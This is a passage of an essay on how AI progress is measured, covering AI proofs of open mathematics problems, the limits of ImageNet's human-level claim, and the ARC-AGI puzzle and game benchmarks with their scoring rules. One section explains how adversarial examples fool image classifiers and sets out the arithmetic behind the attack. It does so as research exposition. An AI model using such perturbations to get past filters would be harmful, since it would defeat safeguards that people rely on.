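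By December, progress on open problems was much easier to measure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Annualized, the recent rate is at least 70 times the old average.

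Counting mentions measures a problem's fame rather than its difficulty, and AI companies have a reason to try famous problems first. The pace may therefore be slower for obscure problems. But mathematicians also have reasons to work on famous problems, and had been trying to solve these for decades.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. To disprove a claim about all whole numbers, one number that breaks it is enough, so a fast machine might succeed just by trying a huge number of candidates. A proof that the claim always holds can't be found that way. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%. AI systems are therefore not relying on counterexamples any more than people do.

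### Proofs that nobody understands

Some philosophers don't accept that these results solve anything. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge has no proof yet. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

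This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on what the machines can do. If mathematicians spent five years working through the code and finally understood it, it would become a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's definition, but Claude's abilities in November 2026 would be unchanged. Human experts have also already worked through at least one of the October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

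The lack of understanding matters more on the view that a problem is solved only when people know how the method works. It was clear why means-ends analysis worked, but it solved only small problems. The 2026 systems solve larger ones, and their developers know how they trained the models, but nobody can explain in comparable detail how a model finds a proof. A forecaster who waits for that kind of explanation before calling a problem solved could miss most of what AI systems can do.

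### Knowledge of the field and an exact check

A stronger objection is that the results are real but mathematics is a special case. In their report on the 2025 ARC Prize contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argue that AI reasoning systems can reliably master a field under two conditions. The underlying model must already contain enough knowledge of the field, and there must be a way to verify answers. People can often learn a field without either, as when someone starts a job in an unfamiliar industry and gets only vague feedback from a manager.

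Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other subject. Models are trained on a huge number of published proofs, and a proof is either valid or not. During training, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and reward only the valid attempts. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that one number theorist said Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so knowledge of the field evidently mattered a great deal.

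The 2026 results are therefore what one would expect if Chollet, Knoop and colleagues are right. They also show that a system that meets the two conditions, a lot of knowledge and a reliable checker, can do much more than many people thought. It can produce results that aren't routine, such as the Unique Games proof.

They also provide some evidence about the second condition. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues say is normal for new mathematics. If most of the others hold up, the model can usually write a correct argument even where nobody has supplied a complete machine-checked version. A checker may therefore matter more in training than in use. But in mathematics there is a definite answer to whether an argument works, so the results are little evidence about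 fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

Amodei largely agrees about where the doubt lies. In the Patel interview, he was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years. His one basic uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thinks models already generalize substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't, and he is almost certain that this will continue. Proving even a famous theorem can't settle whether he is right, because proofs can be checked. Evidence about the first condition has to come from tasks that models know little about beforehand, such as the unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did well in September.

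### Training skills one at a time

Patel's essay makes a different objection, based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay for practice environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, and they hire doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s. Patel argues that this preparation would be pointless if models could learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they can't.

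Patel tells a story about a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and each job contains hundreds of small tasks like this one that change from day to day. He thinks employers value people because nobody has to build a training programme for every task.

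Amodei replies that companies don't intend to cover every skill. They train on a wide range of tasks so that the model will generalize to others, just as training on a wide range of text produced a model that could continue a list of house prices. The mathematical results partly support him. OpenAI's model solved problems in most areas of mathematics, and because the problems were open, OpenAI couldn't have trained it on the answers. In mathematics, at least, a model trained on some problems can learn to solve very different ones.

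But macrophages look different from one lab's slides to the next, whereas a theorem is the same in every university. What the biologist knows about her own lab isn't in any textbook, so a model would have to learn it there. The 2026 results don't address that part of Patel's argument. His either-or is still too strict because, as he admits, it can be cheaper to teach a common skill once, during training, than to have every copy of a model learn it again. A company might therefore pay for training in Excel even if its models could learn it at work.

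The results count more heavily against another of Patel's claims. Some people expect AI systems to automate AI research and then work out how to learn like people. Patel called this "super implausible", because the systems would have to solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for most of a century, and do so without a child's learning abilities. Less than a year later, models with much the same limitation had helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. A system can clearly make major discoveries without learning the way a child does. Patel could answer that AI research has no equivalent of Lean, and that testing a new way of learning may take months and a great deal of computing power. That would be a reason to expect slower progress, but it is a much weaker objection than the one he made.

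### Who frames the problem

In his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that people do the hard part of what looks like machine problem solving when they decide how to represent the problem. The machine then searches the possibilities they have set out. GPS fits this description, because once someone has written down the disks, the legal moves and the ranking of differences, not much of the Tower of Hanoi is left to solve.

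A chessboard puzzle shows how much the representation can matter. The task is to cover a board that is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and so has 62 squares, with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program that tries arrangements one by one has an enormous number to get through. The hard part of avoiding that search is thinking of the squares' colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

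In 2026, machines did this part as well. Nobody gave OpenAI's model the strange new code in the Unique Games proof, or told it to use Sauer's trick on two unrelated problems. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for a person to have supplied the key idea, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of those results. Alpöge's proof is less clear evidence, because he guided Claude for months. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which also implies that he contributed a good deal earlier.

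Roitblat's claim therefore no longer holds if it means that people must find the right way to look at a problem before a machine can solve it. It holds up better if framing a problem means deciding what to ask. Riemann chose the question in 1859, and people had written and vetted its formal statement in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof appeared. The other problems in these counts were open questions that mathematicians already cared about. None of the results is a counterexample to Hassabis's complaint that AI systems can't yet come up with a conjecture as good as Riemann's.

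## Whether a high score shows the ability: the case of pattern recognition

A score on a benchmark for labelling photographs matters only if it is a sign that the system will recognize things in other photographs too, since people have already labelled the ones in the benchmark. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, would be worth having whatever one thinks of the system that found it.

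Pattern recognition was one of Minsky's five areas in 1961. In 2015 it seemed solved, because a program had made fewer mistakes than a person on the field's main test. Over the next few years, other researchers examined what that result meant, and the problem was again considered unsolved.

### How a machine beat the human score

The test was ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognizing objects. Systems trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot", and then labelled 100,000 new photographs. A system could make five guesses per photograph and was marked right if the official label was among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014.

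Two annotators labelled photographs from the test to measure how well people do. They used a web page that showed each photograph beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong, which became the figure for human-level performance. The second practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got about 12.0% wrong.

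*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% from a combination of six neural networks, 0.16 percentage points below the first annotator's measured rate. That rate came from a sample of 1,500 photographs, so the annotator's true error rate could easily have been anywhere between 4% and 6.2%, and the result was effectively a tie with one well-trained person. If the second annotator had set the standard, machines would have beaten the human error rate in 2013.

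The first annotator and GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, also made very different kinds of mistakes, which the averages don't show. More than a third of the annotator's errors were over fine distinctions, in a test with more than 120 kinds of dog. Another quarter came from not realizing that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet was better at both, but about a fifth of its errors were on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects.

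### Four checks on the claim

Researchers then checked the claim by trying new items, changing the conditions, looking for the worst case and investigating how the systems reached their answers. These four checks would suit almost any claim that a sub-problem is solved.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and gave paid online workers the same instructions for checking them. They ran dozens of existing models on 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy, now counting only each model's first guess, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

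The newest models' scores fell slightly less on the new test than older models' did, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This counts against the suspicion that scores fell because developers had spent years tuning their models to the old test, since the newest models had had the most tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

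This showed that the better models really were better, but it weakened the comparison with people. Even with five guesses allowed, the best model lost 6 points, more than thirty times the 2015 lead over people. People might have lost some points too, but such a small lead means little when small changes in how someone picks the photographs can move the score that much.

The second check varied how and where objects were photographed. Online photographs tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs are expected. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs, including some of chairs lying on their backs and teapots in bedrooms. On the 113 kinds of object that are also in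 ImageNet, models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet. In preliminary results, people scored about 95% on the slightly different task of saying which objects were present.

Because the app had set the conditions at random, Barbu and colleagues could work out why accuracy had fallen. For one typical network, accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and viewpoints. Most of the loss disappeared when they kept only the favourable conditions, so the networks had learned what objects such as chairs look like in the photographs that people choose to post.

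### The worst case

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Other networks often misclassified the altered photograph too, even when they had been trained on different pictures. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

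Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such small changes can matter. In the simplest case, a model multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can change every number by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. All the changes then push the total the same way, and it moves by

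ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers the image contains. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, the total moves by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03, which is why ordinary graininess in a photograph does so little harm.

Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this for the same attack to work. On handwritten digits that people could still read easily, the attack raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training the network on such examples cut that to 17.9%, though it was still 81% confident on average in its wrong answers.

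Goodfellow and colleagues compared these networks to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it. The comparison is too harsh if it means the networks had learned nothing, since they did well on photographs that nobody had tampered with. The weakness matters for a filter that people will try to get past, but not for sorting holiday pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, still finds the weakness in most networks of the kind that won the ImageNet contests.

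### What the networks were looking at

The fourth check is about the mechanism. Many researchers thought that networks recognized a cat by building its shape from edges and parts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this by making 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only shapes and textures that all four networks could recognize separately. People and networks then classified the pictures into 16 categories.

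When people picked either the shape or the texture, they picked the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, picked the shape only 22.1% of the time and would label the picture an elephant.

The networks relied on texture because a system could do fairly well on ImageNet, a test of object recognition, with hardly any information about the shapes of objects. A network that was given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of a cat, still had the right label among its five guesses for 70% of the images.

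Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The patch network scored only 10% on the repainted pictures. After training on them, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, with no change to its design, and coped better with nearly every kind of distortion they tried. So neural networks could learn shapes, but the original training hadn't required it.

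Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a rule that works on the standard test but fails under harder conditions. They note that people and animals take shortcuts too. For example, a student may pass a history exam by memorizing dates without being able to explain why anything happened.

### Which gaps closed

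Larger models and more data closed several of these gaps within a few years. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. The best models beat people on most of the sets, though people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The biggest gains came from training on more pictures, up to about a billion, and better designs contributed less.

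Training a network to resist adversarial examples didn't make its vision humanlike in other ways. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of such networks by 50%.

People and models still made different mistakes in 2021. The team measured this with a formula for agreement beyond chance, κ = (o − e) / (1 − e), where o is how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture, and e is how often that would happen by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance. If they actually agreed on 95.25%, κ would be 0.5. Models mostly shared their errors with one another, but much less with people. A machine that is as accurate as a person may therefore still fail where a human colleague wouldn't expect it to.

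Learning from pictures with captions helped too. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained this way, could sort pictures into categories without specific training on them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points, but the gain did not carry over to related tests, where its average robustness fell slightly. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) likewise found that models without ImageNet training held up better under changed conditions than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score.

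*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that scores on ObjectNet rose steadily with model size, and its largest model set a new record. Barbu and colleagues had instead suspected that doing well on ObjectNet would require major changes in network design.

By 2026 the strongest systems were general models that handle both images and text. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six of them on 34 visual abilities in September. These are some of the scores for the best one, GPT-6 Astra, in percent:

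| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics from pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognizing what is in a picture | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra is therefore better than people at mathematics from pictures and worse at counting. Rasheed and colleagues deliberately chose tests that are hard for current models, so the 77% doesn't mean Astra misjudges a quarter of ordinary photographs. They also caution that a human-level score on these tests does not imply the underlying task is solved.

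The gaps were much bigger on other tests from 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used puzzles that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%). That was in July, before Astra came out. *HumanSightBench* (2026) included Astra, and the best score by any model on its text-recognition questions was 45.3%.

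### Construct validity

Astra scored 98.1% on one test of reading text in images, but every model scored below 50% on another. These results could both be correct, because the tests may differ in difficulty or measure different things under similar names. Deciding between these explanations requires examining construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

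Psychologists developed this idea because they can't observe traits such as anxiety directly. They look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. The questions should cover the whole ability. Scores should predict what people do outside the test. They should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns applies the last two to AI. For instance, if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, even if some are harder.

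ImageNet shows that a test can be valid for comparing systems without being valid for deciding whether any of them has the ability. Its ranking of models carried over to Recht's new photographs and largely to ObjectNet, so it was a good guide to which network was better. But it covered a narrow range of viewpoints, and its scores greatly overestimated how well a network would recognize objects in someone's kitchen.

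Most AI benchmarks come with less evidence than ImageNet now has. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, a step that would have shown that the 2015 victory was a tie. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately about how to classify it, so the percentages are approximate, but some are so low that the imprecision hardly matters.

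Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to illustrate how a convenient choice of questions can mislead. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organizers pick numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems won't predict how it does with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability first, sampling questions from its whole range, and separately testing any other skill the questions happen to require.

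### Failing with the ability, and passing without it

That last recommendation reflects an old distinction in linguistics between competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may botch a sentence in a language they know perfectly well. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people with machines often ignore this distinction, and that we tend to conclude a machine lacks the ability when it fails but look for an excuse when a person does.

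Almost half of the second ImageNet annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list, though that person could probably see the object clearly. Machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as an unfamiliar answer format or a harness that loses their notes.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a comparison whose set-up favoured one side. Researchers cropped photographs until people could only just recognize them, then cropped slightly more. People's success rate fell by 71 points on average and the machines' by only 14, so the researchers concluded that human vision uses features that machines lack. But they had chosen the crops to be at the limit of what people can recognize. When another team used a machine to choose the crops, the machine's success rate fell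 sharply and people's hardly changed.

It also helps to find out at which step a system failed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. For still images, 66% of the failures were perception errors, most often mistaking which way something was facing or what it was. A low score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason, and better evidence that models still have some of the trouble with orientation that ObjectNet exposed.

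Some of the labels used to score answers are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, whereas the organizers had put the share at 0.3% in 2014. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. Another problem is that a third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. Both sides in the 2015 contest got 5% wrong, but the labels they were trying to match had a much higher error rate. They could still score 95% because one of the five guesses allowed for each photograph may match a wrong label.

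With the corrected labels, the accuracy of general image-and-text models rose by 5 to 6 points, while models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2. The ImageNet-trained models had probably learned some of the labellers' habits, which raised their scores under the old labels. Harder versions of the test can have more labelling errors, because mislabelled pictures are hard to tell from difficult ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one collection, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. The new labels aren't perfect either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators rechecked difficult pictures without knowing who had given each answer. About half the time they accepted the answer of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, either instead of their colleagues' answer or alongside it.

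### The Winograd schemas

Machines have also passed a language test without settling whether they have the ability it was meant to measure. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and a system that relies only on the words the two versions share will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs, called Winograd schemas, in 2012. They expected that a machine would need common sense to pass it.

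By 2019, language models trained on similar sentences were getting more than 90% right. Davis and Morgenstern, writing with three other researchers in 2022, agreed that the test had been beaten but denied that the models had common sense. Their objection is more defensible than it looks, because training on similar sentences gave models a way to succeed that the test was meant to rule out, but it does resemble the kind of retreat that Chen and colleagues complain about. It would have been more convincing if the designers had stated in 2012 what else a system with common sense should be able to do. Doubts about the models of 2019 also don't automatically apply to those of 2026, which are far stronger.

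### What a perfect classifier would give us

Suppose a system passed every check, and computers could correctly categorize any picture as easily as they now sort a list of names. In Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen asks what else we could then do. He finds surprisingly little and says he is disappointed with his answers.

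A perfect classifier wouldn't necessarily be able to outline each object in a picture. A program that could do that might still fail on video, where it has to recognize that a cyclist who passes behind a van is the same one who comes out on the other side. This fits quite well with the 2026 results of Rasheed and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Astra beat a specialist program at outlining objects in still pictures but was several points behind one on video.

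Nielsen's other example is a program that translates mathematics books perfectly. It might in some sense understand the mathematics, but it only translates, so nobody could ask it a question or get it to prove a theorem. He therefore doubts that any narrow task is AI-complete. Even if solving the task required general understanding, people might be unable to use that understanding for anything else.

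General models have largely removed that obstacle, because people can ask them for almost anything in ordinary language. One model can now translate a proof, answer questions about it and look for a new proof. But developers built these models by training them on a huge range of text and tasks, and perfecting a classifier would not have produced one.

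## Learning in a new domain: the ARC-AGI tests

A company can train a system to recognize objects by showing it a billion photographs, but it can't prepare a system for a new domain, because a domain it has prepared for is no longer new. Testing whether a system can learn in a new domain therefore requires continually inventing tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. ARC Prize now has three such tests. The best AI systems score above 95% on all three, though their scores on the latest depend heavily on how much they can remember from one move to the next.

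### Puzzles on a grid

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, along with his theory of intelligence as efficient learning. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The test-taker gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world.

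The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o scoring 5% four years later. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network briefly retrains on a puzzle's examples before it answers.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second run cost about $4,560 a puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to do one. Chollet thought that earlier models could only retrieve methods stored during training, whereas o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning to put together a new method for each puzzle. He was partly guessing, because OpenAI hadn't published how o3 worked.

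Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with. Two people who took the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* mentions a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set of puzzles. On that set, o3 scored 83% even in its cheaper run.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, which often have several steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as before. eWeek reported that a human panel averaged 60%, while o1-pro, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, scored 1%. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 reached 75% in a harness from the company Poetiq, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize's verified scores, listed in its *Results*, were 92.5% for GPT-5.6 by July 2026 and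 95.8% for GPT-6.2 by November.

### Preparing for puzzles nobody has seen

ARC Prize kept the scored puzzles private, but developers can exploit their similarity to the public ones. They can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, little in the private set would be unfamiliar to the model.

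ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the leading models. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code without being told it. Chollet and colleagues write that they can't tell whether companies did this on purpose or how much it raised the scores. o3 certainly had some preparation, since OpenAI trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, because those puzzles exist to teach the format. But when ARC Prize published the result, it hadn't tested a version of o3 without that training.

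A very small network, with 7 million weights and no training in language, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. So a system can get a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 without anything like general intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, each with at least six levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

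Players have to work out the rules and the aim of each game themselves. An AI is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner.

The designers left words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. After the tutorial, a player pressing keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

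The games also had to differ from existing video games and from one another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical check for the second requirement. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is lenient, because two games can pass even if their solutions share most of their code. Suppose each game takes 500 lines of code to solve, and 400 of those lines are the same. One program for both would need 600 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 1,000, so the pair would pass.

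ARC Prize divided the games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play. They are easier than the rest and deliberately don't cover all the mechanics in the other sets.
- 55 semi-private games, for testing companies' models. ARC Prize has to send these games to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak.
- 55 fully private games, for an annual competition in which systems run without internet access.

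This reverses the earlier approach. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty to imitate.

### How people did

To find out whether the games were easy for people, ARC Prize paid more than 450 members of the public to play them at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game, with no instructions, and earned roughly $130 for the session plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

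That is what ARC Prize means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. The results for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did.

### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many moves a player needs, including the moves spent finding out how the game works. Thinking between moves is free. For each level l, the scorer compares the player's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

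level score sₗ = (hₗ / aₗ)²

The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on:

game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The final score is the average over all the games. Take a game with five levels and a baseline of 10 moves on each:

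| Level | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 2.0000 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.7500 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | 4 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 40 | 6.25% | 5 | 0.3125 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **5.0625** |

The AI scores 5.0625 / 15, or 33.75%, even though it completed every level. If it had never finished level 5, it would still have scored 31.7%. An AI can therefore score about a third either by finishing every level slowly or by playing quickly and getting stuck. ARC Prize also stops an AI that uses more than five times the human median on a level, partly because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

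An AI that beats the baseline on a level earns extra credit, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere, although no game can score above 100%. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026), two papers on playing these games, both give the limit as 115%. With either limit, an AI can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level.

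ARC Prize first used the second-best human player as the baseline. It switched to the median because one lucky run could otherwise set a standard that hardly anyone could reach. This change and a higher limit on extra credit together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### From 0.5% to 100%

When the test launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested. In 2025, a much simpler system had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in an early version of the test. It used a small network to predict which moves would change the picture, then tried as many of them as it could. It relied mostly on chance to find a winning combination, so it got a higher score without the kind of learning that the test was meant to measure.

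ARC Prize read through 160 recorded games that spring to see how the language models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three patterns:

- Models noticed what a move did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had discovered how to turn the container by its fourth move and how to dip it by its sixth, yet never used the two together to copy the picture.
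- They mistook a game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout.
- They won a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing shapes into place, and it never recovered.

The third pattern is a warning against reading too much into partial success, since the recording of level 1 looked like a clean win.

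Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its own company's method of retaining earlier work. By November, models from three companies had passed 97% with the adapter. The table's standard-harness scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

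| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These are each model's best results, and the two columns don't always use the same reasoning setting. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 79.3% in the standard harness at the setting that gave it 97.7% with the adapter.

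ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Contestants' systems had to run offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't use the largest models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limit for the ARC-AGI-3 contest as one graphics processor for nine hours. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won that contest with 72.56%, and that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. A $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

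*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is an entrant's account of how such a system learns. The system runs on an openly available language model. It makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything the system learns during that game is in its notes and the model's current input. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

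### The dispute over memory

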